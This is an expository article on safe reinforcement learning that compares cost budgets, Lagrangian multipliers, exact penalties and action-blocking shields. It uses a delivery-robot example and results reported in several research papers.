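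A budget on average cost lets low risk in some states offset high risk in others, and a limit that applies from every state prevents this. Suppose half of the delivery robot's episodes start in an empty warehouse and half in a crowded one. The robot could meet an average budget of 0.05 with a collision risk of 0.01 in the empty warehouse and 0.09 in the crowded one. A limit of 0.05 from every state would rule this out. One of the forms that Wachi and colleagues list instead limits the expected cost at each time step. It averages across all episodes at that step, so low risk in one place can still offset high risk in another.

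A limit at every state needs a multiplier for every state, because a single one penalises safe and dangerous states equally. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to calculate each state's multiplier. Multipliers produced this way swing even more than a single multiplier, because raising the penalty in one state also changes it in similar states. To reduce these swings, the method adds a second penalty, proportional to the square of the violation, that takes effect immediately. It also calculates a target value for each state's multiplier and trains the network to match it, instead of adjusting the network's parameters directly according to the violation.

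An algorithm can make a total limit certain by adding the remaining budget to the state. The agent can then take risks early and become more careful as the budget runs out. Sauté RL, which Wachi and colleagues include in their survey, works this way and is theoretically guaranteed to be safe once training has converged.

### How well the algorithms keep their budgets

Many of today's tests derive from Safety Gym, a set of tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, in which simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in the original comparison, despite CPO's stronger theory. The PID controller then set a new best result in 2020. Researchers have since moved to its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which also includes running tasks with speed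 limits.

Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve algorithms on nine of these tasks in 2026, with a limit of 25 on mean cost per episode and five runs per algorithm. Their own algorithm, CSPO, adds a temporary amount to the multiplier whenever the policy is over budget. The addition is smaller when cost responds more strongly to changes in the policy, which makes overshooting less likely. The table compares CSPO with an ordinary multiplier and a PID multiplier, both added to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. Each cell gives return, then cost, and bold marks a mean cost above 25.

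| Task | CSPO | PPO, ordinary multiplier | PPO, PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / **25.3** |
| Humanoid (speed limit) | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / **25.5** | 6,417 / **26.4** |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 91 / 4.8 | 64 / **30.5** | 67 / 24.7 |
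| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / **26.8** | 6.2 / 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / **25.8** | −1.4 / **32.7** |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / **25.1** |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 |

Most of the overruns were small. The ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit on four tasks, by 2% to 22%. The PID multiplier also exceeded it on four, and it earned very little reward on the navigation tasks. CPO exceeded the limit on several tasks, with a mean cost of 33.3 on CarButton. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but it wasn't always the best feasible choice, since the PID multiplier earned far more reward on HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues used different values of CSPO's main constant for the running and navigation tasks.

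An agent that succeeds under a cost budget still causes plenty of harm. In the navigation tasks, CSPO's mean costs lie between 23 and 25. This is correct under the problem's definition, because an agent that can earn more reward by using up its budget should do so.

Yu and colleagues ran five speed-limit tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, and their results show that a budget can reduce return substantially. On Ant, PPO with no budget earned a return of 5,978 at a mean cost of 958. With an ordinary multiplier, it earned 3,206 at a cost of 22.5, and with their own method, structural dual adaptation, it earned 3,200 at 19.7. On Hopper, the ordinary multiplier earned 962 and their method 1,682, both within budget. On Swimmer, the ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit, with a mean cost of 28.0. Their method stayed within it at 20.4 and earned almost the same mean return as PPO without a budget,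 though results differed widely between runs.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On HalfCheetah, PPO with an ordinary multiplier scored 1,841 in tests by Belouadah and colleagues and 2,940 in tests by Yu and colleagues. This gap is larger than most gaps between algorithms within either paper.

### Violations during training

A policy that ends within budget may have exceeded it for much of training. The next table gives the share of training during which cost was above the limit. The first four rows come from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from Yu and colleagues.

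| Task and base algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| Ant, PPO | 39% | – | 7% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 42% | – | 13% |

The new method in the first four rows uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which changes the PID multiplier in two ways. It replaces the fixed budget with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to d, so the multiplier doesn't rise sharply at the start. It also continually estimates the effect of everything else that affects cost, such as changes in the policy, and corrects for it. In a separate test on RacecarGoal with PPO, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%.

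The final policies on Swimmer show a similar benefit. With TRPO, replacing the PID multiplier with the ADRC version raised the return from 28.7 to 36.3, lowered the mean cost from 21.3 to 19.0 and cut the violation rate from 38% to 12%. With PPO, the ADRC version also reduced cost and violations, but the return was slightly lower.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid tuning by trial and error. It sets one of its constants automatically, but its results still depend heavily on another. On RacecarGoal, changing that constant from 1 to 0.01 reduced the violation rate from 70% to 20%. The method also made little difference on that task with two other base algorithms, DDPG and TD3. With both, cost was over the limit for about 70% of training under every kind of multiplier.

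Structural dual adaptation, in the last two rows, calculates a new multiplier from each batch of episodes. An extra term discourages large multipliers, so the multiplier changes smoothly instead of jumping between zero and the maximum. The calculation also uses the mean cost and a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost reaches half the budget.

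The early start explains only part of the improvement. An agent that aims below the limit will cross it less often, so Yu and colleagues tested a version with a fixed margin of half the budget. On Ant, that version was still over the limit in 25% of updates, compared with 7% for the full method. The full method's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update on Ant as the ordinary one, so the improvement didn't come from a steadier multiplier. Larger changes aren't enough by themselves either, because the multiplier in the fixed-margin version changed by almost the same amount as in the full method.

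Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested their multiplier network, designed to apply limits at every state, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They report the best overall balance of return and cost, with smaller swings than an earlier multiplier network. In a navigation task, the network learned to assign higher multipliers around obstacles when the robot was moving faster and needed more room to brake. However, the experiments relaxed the limit on expected future cost from 0 to 0.1 to keep the agent from becoming too cautious, so they don't test a rule that forbids every unsafe step.

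A trained agent can far exceed a strict budget, as results from HASARD show. HASARD is a set of video-game-like tasks in which the agent sees only images. Yu and colleagues compared algorithms there in 18 settings, using earlier runs for every method except their own. PPO with an ordinary multiplier was over budget in 15 settings, by less than 15% in 14 of them. PPO with the Sauté method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit, had a mean cost above the limit in 11 settings, including one where it averaged 424 against a budget of 50.

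## Can a well-chosen penalty do everything a budget does?

The Lagrangian method trains an agent with a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight until the agent stays within its budget. This suggests that a budget is just a penalty whose correct weight the designers don't yet know. A reviewer of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS took roughly this view, writing that constraints can typically go into the reward but are often much easier to specify directly. If so, the choice between a penalty and a budget is a matter of convenience.

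### The argument that it can

Call J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), the quantity that the Lagrangian method optimises, a policy's penalised score. It ranks policies in the same order as the ordinary penalised return, because the two differ only by the constant λd. The argument has four steps:

1. At every weight, the best penalised score is at least as high as the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget never scores less than its return.
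2. At some weight λ*, the two are equal.
3. The best policy within the budget is therefore also one of the best policies under the penalty λ*.
4. Designers who know λ* can therefore drop the budget and train the agent with that penalty.

The difficult part is the equality at λ*. The difference between the lowest of the best penalised scores and the best return within the budget is called the duality gap, and in many problems it is not zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is zero for constrained Markov decision processes if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every budget.

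The proof uses visit counts, as the linear program does. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their visit counts, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. So if one budget allows a return of 6 and another allows 10, the budget halfway between them allows at least 8. A graph of the best return against the budget therefore never curves upwards. At each point, a straight line can touch the graph without passing below it anywhere, and λ* is the slope of that line.

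For the delivery robot, the best return rises from 0 to 6 as the budget increases from 0 to 0.02, and from 6 to 10 as the budget increases from 0.02 to 0.10. The slopes, 300 and 50, equal the penalty weights at which the penalised robot changes its behaviour. At a budget of 0.05, the slope is 50, and the best penalised score is 10 at λ = 0, 7.5 at λ = 50 and 9 at λ = 100. The lowest of these scores, 7.5, is also the best return achievable within the budget.

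The theorem covers all randomised policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that this limitation matters little if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, its normalised visit counts differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, or 100ε when γ = 0.99.

The equality can fail when the designers know only a range for the transition probabilities and want the budget to hold for the worst ones in it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a gap that disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. Each policy may have a different worst case, so averaging two policies' visit counts no longer works.

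### A tie at the right weight

Even when the gap is zero, the argument fails at its last step. At a weight of 50, both routes have a penalised return of 5, and so does every mixture of them. With a budget of 0.05, the best mixture takes the short route 37.5% of the time. Taking it more often exceeds the budget, and taking it less often lowers the unpenalised return. An algorithm that maximises penalised return could produce any mixture, including one that takes the short route every time and causes twice the permitted number of collisions. Changing the weight slightly breaks the tie, but then the robot always takes the same route.

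*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties are common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never chooses at random, and adding a penalty to the reward doesn't change this. But under a budget, the best policy often must choose at random. That policy is also optimal under the penalty λ*, so it must tie with one that never chooses at random.

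The same four researchers called the two problems equivalent in their 2019 paper but not equivalent in this one, from 2021. Both statements can be true if the first is about the best achievable value and the second is about the policies that achieve it.

A penalty can replace a budget when no tie arises. If the robot's budget is 0.02, the best policy is always to take the long route, and any penalty weight between 50 and 300 produces that policy. But the designers would need to know the collision rates to work out this range.

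### A task that no weighting singles out

A weight of 50 at least rules out staying put, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which every policy scores the same under the right weights. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. One optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each place a third of the agent's time.

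To turn this into an ordinary reward, the designers give the agent 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. That leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂ together. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays in R₂ forever. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including staying in R₁ forever.

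Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no fixed weights ensure that an agent learns to meet the requirements. An agent trained with weights of 1 could still find the right policy, but only by luck.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

With a changing multiplier, the delivery robot achieves the right mixture of routes only on average, by switching between them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the switching continue after training. They add the multiplier λ to the state, so the agent learns a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximises penalised return for every value of λ. After deployment, λ starts at zero and goes up or down according to the costs the agent incurs.

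Suppose the robot's λ rises by 19 after each collision and falls by 1 after each episode without one. The robot takes the short route while λ is below 50 and the long route while it is above. In the long run the rises and falls must balance, so one episode in twenty ends in a collision, which matches the budget of 0.05. The robot reaches this rate by taking the short route in 37.5% of episodes. It also becomes more careful after a collision, unlike a robot that chooses its route at random with fixed odds.

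The proof shows that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run average costs end up within every budget, and its long-run average return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. It does not cover the early episodes. Since λ starts at zero, the robot takes the short route for several dozen episodes before it first changes route. The agent must also keep detecting collisions after deployment, which an agent trained with a fixed penalty does not need to do.

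In the three-place task, the researchers' agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying there, and its time in R₁ averaged one third. For comparison, an agent trained with a standard method, which adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, had to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier changed. In one case the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the behaviour changed only after about 390,000. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and all 100 runs of the new method met the four requirements.

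Designers could instead average all the policies from training into one randomized policy. With neural networks, this usually means storing every network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

### Recording the accumulated cost in the state

Another repair is to add the cost so far to the state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) do this in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* to penalise only the episodes that go over the limit, d. The penalty is zero while the total cost is within d. At the step that takes the total over d, the penalty is λ times the whole total so far, and after that it is λ times each new cost.

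They prove that a large enough λ always produces a policy whose expected cost is within the budget, but not that this policy has the highest return. For the delivery robot, their formula gives a λ of 200. Any collision puts an episode over the budget of 0.05, so their penalty is λ per collision, the same as an ordinary penalty. With λ at 200, the robot always takes the long route and earns 6 instead of 7.5.

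Their worked example has a similar shortfall. An agent with a budget of 4 chooses among three paths, and must give each a probability of at least 0.1. Two paths have a return of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a return of 3 and a cost of 3. An ordinary penalty favours the third path once the weight is above 2.5. Theirs does so above 1, because the third path no longer incurs a penalty. In both cases the agent takes the third path 80% of the time, for an expected return of 4. Taking it half the time would give an expected cost of exactly 4 and an expected return of 5.5.

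Jiang and colleagues also describe a method that, like Sauté RL, tracks cost in the state to keep every episode within the limit. In their method, the reward becomes minus infinity once total cost passes the limit. With a limit of 0.05 in every episode, the delivery robot could never risk a collision and would have to stay put.

### Penalising only the excess

A penalty can reproduce the budget exactly if it applies to the policy's average cost above the budget instead of to each collision. The agent then maximises

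J(π) − κ·max(0, C(π) − d)

where κ is a fixed weight. The table compares the two kinds of penalty for the delivery robot with a budget of 0.05.

| Policy | Return | Expected cost | Penalty on each collision, weight 50 | Penalty on each collision, weight 100 | Penalty on the excess, κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 6 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Short route 37.5% of the time, otherwise long route | 7.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
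| Short route | 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Below the budget, each extra short trip increases the robot's return without a penalty. Above it, each extra unit of expected cost adds 50 to the return but incurs a penalty of 100. The score therefore peaks exactly at the budget, as it does for every κ above 50.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply such a penalty at each policy update. Their theorem states that the penalised and budgeted updates have the same optimal solutions if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. The delivery robot example suggests that κ must be strictly larger, because at κ = 50 every mixture with 37.5% or more short trips scores the same, 7.5.

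Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a finite weight is enough. A penalty on the square of the excess is not exact, because it is almost flat just above the budget. With that penalty, the robot's cost would settle 25/κ above the budget, which is 0.025 at κ = 1,000 and stays above zero for any finite κ.

Neither form is an ordinary penalty, because neither can be written as a reward function of the robot's state and action. The right amount to subtract for a collision depends on how often the policy collides on average. The algorithm has to estimate that average from a batch of episodes and compare it with the limit d, so designers who use an exact penalty still have to set a budget.

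Researchers disagree on how easy κ is to choose. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with κ, but report stable learning over a wide range of values. Belouadah and colleagues reply that penalty methods need careful tuning and otherwise produce policies that are too cautious or keep breaking the limit. Their own method, CSPO, adds a temporary term to the multiplier, derived from a penalty on the square of the excess. They prove that this term does not change the solutions of the first-order optimality conditions, because it is zero whenever the policy is within budget.

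### Can any reward express a budget?

So far the penalties have all been multiples of the cost. Designers could also write a completely different reward. Whether that would help is part of a wider debate about the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Csaba Szepesvári challenged it in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). He observed that people often find it easiest to specify a problem using several objectives, and showed that a constrained problem generally cannot be converted into an ordinary one with a single reward.

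Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by identifying the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as preferences between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms: the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and one about how preferences carry over time. Budgets can violate two of the standard axioms.

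One is independence, which says that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when an equal chance of some third outcome is mixed into both. Under a budget of 0.05, the designers of the delivery robot prefer the long route to the short one, which is over budget. Now suppose the robot stays put in half of all episodes. Taking the long route in the other half gives a return of 3 and a cost of 0.01, while taking the short route gives 5 and 0.05. Both are within budget, so the designers now prefer the short route.

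The other is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference. The designers prefer the 37.5% mixture to the long route, and the long route to the short one. Continuity therefore requires some blend of the 37.5% mixture and the short route to be exactly as good as the long route. But the 37.5% mixture already uses the whole budget, so adding even one short trip in a million makes the blend unacceptable.

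Bowling and colleagues therefore agree with Szepesvári that a reward cannot always express a budget. They conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their definition of goals and purposes. Whether this counts against budgets depends on the harm. If every collision does the same damage however many others occur, independence is reasonable and a penalty is the better model. But if the limit exists because the warehouse would lose its licence above a certain collision rate, the value of avoiding one collision depends on how many others occur.

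Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result without the axioms. They prove that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a combination of several rewards only if that combination is a weighted sum. A rule that puts meeting a threshold first and the other reward second is not a weighted sum, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none can exceed it.

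This result concerns whether a reward can rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate point out that some reward will always make a single chosen policy optimal, provided that the policy depends only on the current state and never chooses at random. They prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. With a budget of 0.02 and a weight of 100, for example, the delivery robot's optimal policy is correct. But splitting trips equally between the two routes scores 8 − 6 = 2 and staying put scores 0, so the penalty ranks a policy with three times the permitted cost above one that causes no harm.

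*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) extends the negative result to goals defined by convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, a class that includes constrained problems. It shows that a fixed reward cannot express this class. Continuing to update the multiplier λ after training avoids this limit because it changes the agent's effective reward over time.

### Budgets that conflict with themselves over time

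Another objection, raised by Moshe Haviv in 1996, is that a policy that is optimal under a budget at the start can stop being optimal partway through. Take again the robot that starts half its episodes in an empty warehouse and half in a crowded one. Suppose the short route's collision risk is 0.01 in the empty warehouse and 0.09 in the crowded one, while the long route's is 0.02 in both. The returns are still 10 and 6. With a budget of 0.05, the best plan is to take the short route every time, because its average risk is exactly 0.05.

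Now suppose the robot is in the crowded warehouse and its designers solve the problem again from there with the same budget. Always taking the short route would now exceed the budget, so the best policy takes it only 43% of the time. This differs from the original plan, even though that plan already allowed for the robot ending up in the crowded warehouse.

A fixed penalty does not have this problem. At a weight of 50, the short route in the crowded warehouse is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the long route is worth 5, whether the designers calculate this before or after the robot arrives there. Past costs and other possible starting points do not affect the comparison.

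Defenders of budgets can reply that solving the problem again with the same budget of 0.05 changes the constraint, because the designers agreed to an average of 0.05 over both warehouses rather than 0.05 in each. If the designers keep the multiplier instead of the budget when they solve the problem again, the original plan remains optimal.

### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that designers should not use fixed penalties by default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their argument covers deep learning in general, but they exempt penalties that apply only to the violation of a limit, such as the exact penalties above.

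They first argue that the right weight may not exist. In their example, a program must minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. Every penalty weight pushes x to one end of the range, but the correct answer lies in between. This is worse than the delivery robot example, where the correct policy at least tied for best.

Random policies usually prevent this problem in reinforcement learning by filling in the values between two extremes. The problem returns if the designers want the robot to take the same route every time. Suppose they add a middle route with a return of 7 and a collision risk of 0.05. It is the best single route within the budget, but with a penalty it scores higher than the short route only at weights above 60 and higher than the long route only at weights below about 33, so no weight selects it.

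Ramirez and colleagues also argue that tuning penalty weights takes many training runs. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty that came closest to the target. The comparison somewhat favours the multiplier, because they acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable penalty, but such a search takes more training runs. In another test, they needed seven runs to find a penalty weight that removed half of a network's parameters, while a constrained method can do this in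 one.

Their remaining argument is that a stated limit makes a team easier to hold accountable. Raising a collision limit from 2% to 5% visibly relaxes a safety requirement, while lowering a penalty weight from 100 to 40 may do the same but looks like routine tuning. Outsiders can also check whether the finished system meets a stated limit.

Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections. They accept that a penalty is often the better model for a preference or for a quantity with no clear threshold. They answer the objection that penalties are simpler by pointing out that a Lagrangian method can use almost the same training code, and they found that running time increased by about 5% in one test and 2% in another. They also accept that a moderately tuned penalty often gives a reasonable compromise, but that compromise may still break a non-negotiable limit.

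The objection that constrained problems are hard to solve is stronger. In their cosine example, the ordinary multiplier update doesn't converge, and they had to use a version with a proportional term, like the one in the PID controller. They respond that this is a reason to develop better constrained methods, since using a penalty only shifts the difficulty to choosing its weight.

The last objection to constraints is that a system can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer penalties, but neither method protects designers if the warehouse changes after training.

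## Shields: blocking actions before they happen

A shield controls which actions reach the environment, whereas penalties and cost budgets influence which policy the agent learns. If the delivery robot chooses a forbidden route, the shield stops the robot before it sets off. This works from the first training episode, before the robot has learned anything.

Engineers compute a shield from a safety model, which describes how actions lead to harm. The model can leave out anything that affects only the reward, such as which parcels are worth most. But if it is wrong about which actions lead to harm, the shield can allow harmful actions or block safe ones.

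Roderick Bloem and others first proposed shields in 2015, in research on verifying control software. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

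Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both with a function risk(s, a), the probability of harm after action a in state s, and a threshold ε:

pre(s) = all actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ ε

post(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ ε, and f(s, a) otherwise

The designers choose the replacement rule f. It can return a fixed action (such as braking), the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent values most. Suppose the delivery robot always tries to take the short route and the shield forbids it. The robot stays put and earns 0 if f returns the least risky action, but takes the long route and earns 6 if f returns the safe action with the highest return.

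A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Common algorithms such as PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and engineers can add one to a finished policy. However, replacing an agent's actions during training can distort what it learns.

### Computing an absolute shield

An absolute shield rules out harm completely, so it must block actions that make later harm unavoidable as well as those that cause harm immediately. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge.

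To plan ahead in this way, the shield's designers treat the problem as a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks the worst result that the safety model allows, however unlikely. The computation works backwards from harm:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Add every state from which the environment can force a move to a dangerous state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing.

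The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can always avoid harm. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, since otherwise the second step would have removed it. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as an example. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

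Suppose the model counts whole litres. The first round of the computation adds states that are one second from failure. If the valve has to stay open for another second and the level is 98, the tank could reach 100. The second round adds states that are two seconds from failure, and the third adds nothing, because in every remaining state the agent has a safe choice. The dangerous states are:

| Valve position | Seconds before the agent may change it | Dangerous levels (litres) |
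|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 98–99 |
| Open | 2 | 96–99 |
| Closed | 1 | 1 |
| Closed | 2 | 1–2 |

A closed valve at 94 litres is safe because the agent can leave it closed. The shield blocks the agent from opening it, since that could raise the level to 96 with two seconds still to wait. For similar reasons, it blocks closing the valve below 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits, with a shield that prevents opening the valve above 93 litres or closing it below 4. Their full game had 602 states, and their software computed the shield in less than a second.

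They prove that such shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that an agent that starts in the winning region never causes harm, because every allowed action keeps it there. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the safety model, the action would create some chance of harm that no later choice could remove. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the environment can do. For example, the tank could still overflow if the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, more than the model allows.

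A shield that treats every possible result as equally important can be very restrictive. For example, both of the delivery robot's routes can end in a collision, so an absolute shield forces it to stay where it is.

An absolute shield can work very well when a safe way to do the task exists. In the first drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a second drone tries to hit a delivery drone, and the shield guaranteed that the delivery drone would avoid a collision however the second drone moved. The researchers trained one agent with a pre-shield and one without, five times each. The shielded drone never collided. It also learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward.

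Pranger and Könighofer found a larger difference in another grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent received −1 each time the opponent caught it but never learned an effective way to escape. Both demonstrations used small grids with a known safety model. Pranger and Könighofer also tried only one penalty, so their result doesn't show how a well-tuned penalty would have performed.

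### Probabilistic shields

When every useful action carries some risk, designers can limit the risk instead of ruling it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) computes the probability of harm after each action, assuming the agent then behaves as safely as possible.

Let m_h(s) be the lowest probability of harm within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and m₀(s) is 0 in every other state. For all other states and longer horizons,

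risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m_{h−1}(s′)

m_h(s) = the smallest risk_h(s, a) among the available actions

The sum covers all possible next states s′. The computation starts with one step, uses those results for two steps, and continues up to the chosen horizon. In the most common version, the shield blocks every action whose risk is above ε.

The horizon is usually finite because even a tiny risk at every step makes harm almost certain over unlimited time. Designers might set it to the length of a mission or the life of a battery. A horizon that is too short can leave an agent unable to avoid harm. If a robot needs eight steps to stop and the shield checks only five steps ahead, the shield may approve every action until a crash is unavoidable.

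*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for large environments that calculates risks while the agent is running, instead of storing them for every state in advance. For example, while a service robot drives down a corridor, the shield can analyse the choices at the next junction. The calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so the robot must be able to wait at the junction until it finishes.

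For the delivery robot, one step is enough, and the risks are the collision probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0. The table compares a shield that checks each route separately with a cost budget set to the same limit.

| Limit | Routes the shield allows | Best return with the shield | Best return with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Stay put | 0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | Long route, stay put | 6 | 6 |
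| 0.05 | Long route, stay put | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | All three | 10 | 10 |

With a limit of 0.05, the robot earns more reward under the budget than under the shield, because the budget lets it take the short route some of the time and the shield never does.

Jansen and colleagues originally used a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk in that state, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes, even when every action is dangerous. An absolute threshold can block every action, in which case Pranger and Könighofer's software allows only the least risky ones.

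A relative threshold also has a drawback. In the delivery robot example, staying put has zero risk, so the shield blocks both routes for every δ above zero. If the robot had to make a delivery, the lowest risk would be 0.02, and the shield would allow the short route for any δ up to 0.2.

The second drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used the windy grid, a horizon of 20 steps and absolute thresholds (ε) of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes into buildings. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. With ε = 0.00, it flew around them, which lowered its final reward.

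The shielded drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and got higher returns than the unshielded drone. A shield only removes options, so it can't raise the highest possible return. The unshielded drone had failed to find a policy as good as theirs.

### How approved risks add up

A probabilistic shield can approve every action correctly and still allow far more harm than its threshold suggests. Suppose a robot makes four moves, and its designers want at most a 0.10 probability of a collision over all four. At each step it can make a fast move with a collision risk of 0.08 or a slow move with no risk.

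Before the first move, the shield calculates that a fast move followed by three slow ones has a total risk of 0.08, so it approves the fast move. If there is no collision, the same calculation applies at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. A robot that always moves fast has a collision probability of

1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28

This is almost three times the limit. Even two fast moves exceed it, with a probability of about 0.15.

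Each calculation assumes that the robot will be as careful as possible from then on, but nothing makes it do so. The shield also ignores the risks that the robot has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar four-step example and accepts this result. It argues that a shield that counts past risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it restricts an agent even for past risks that caused no harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, and acknowledges that the guarantee can fail in some states as a result.

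Counting only future risk makes sense if the designers care about the danger at each moment. If they care about the whole run, they could divide the 0.10 limit by the number of steps, which gives 0.025 per move. The total would then stay within the limit, but the shield would block every fast move, even though one fast move is within the 0.10 limit.

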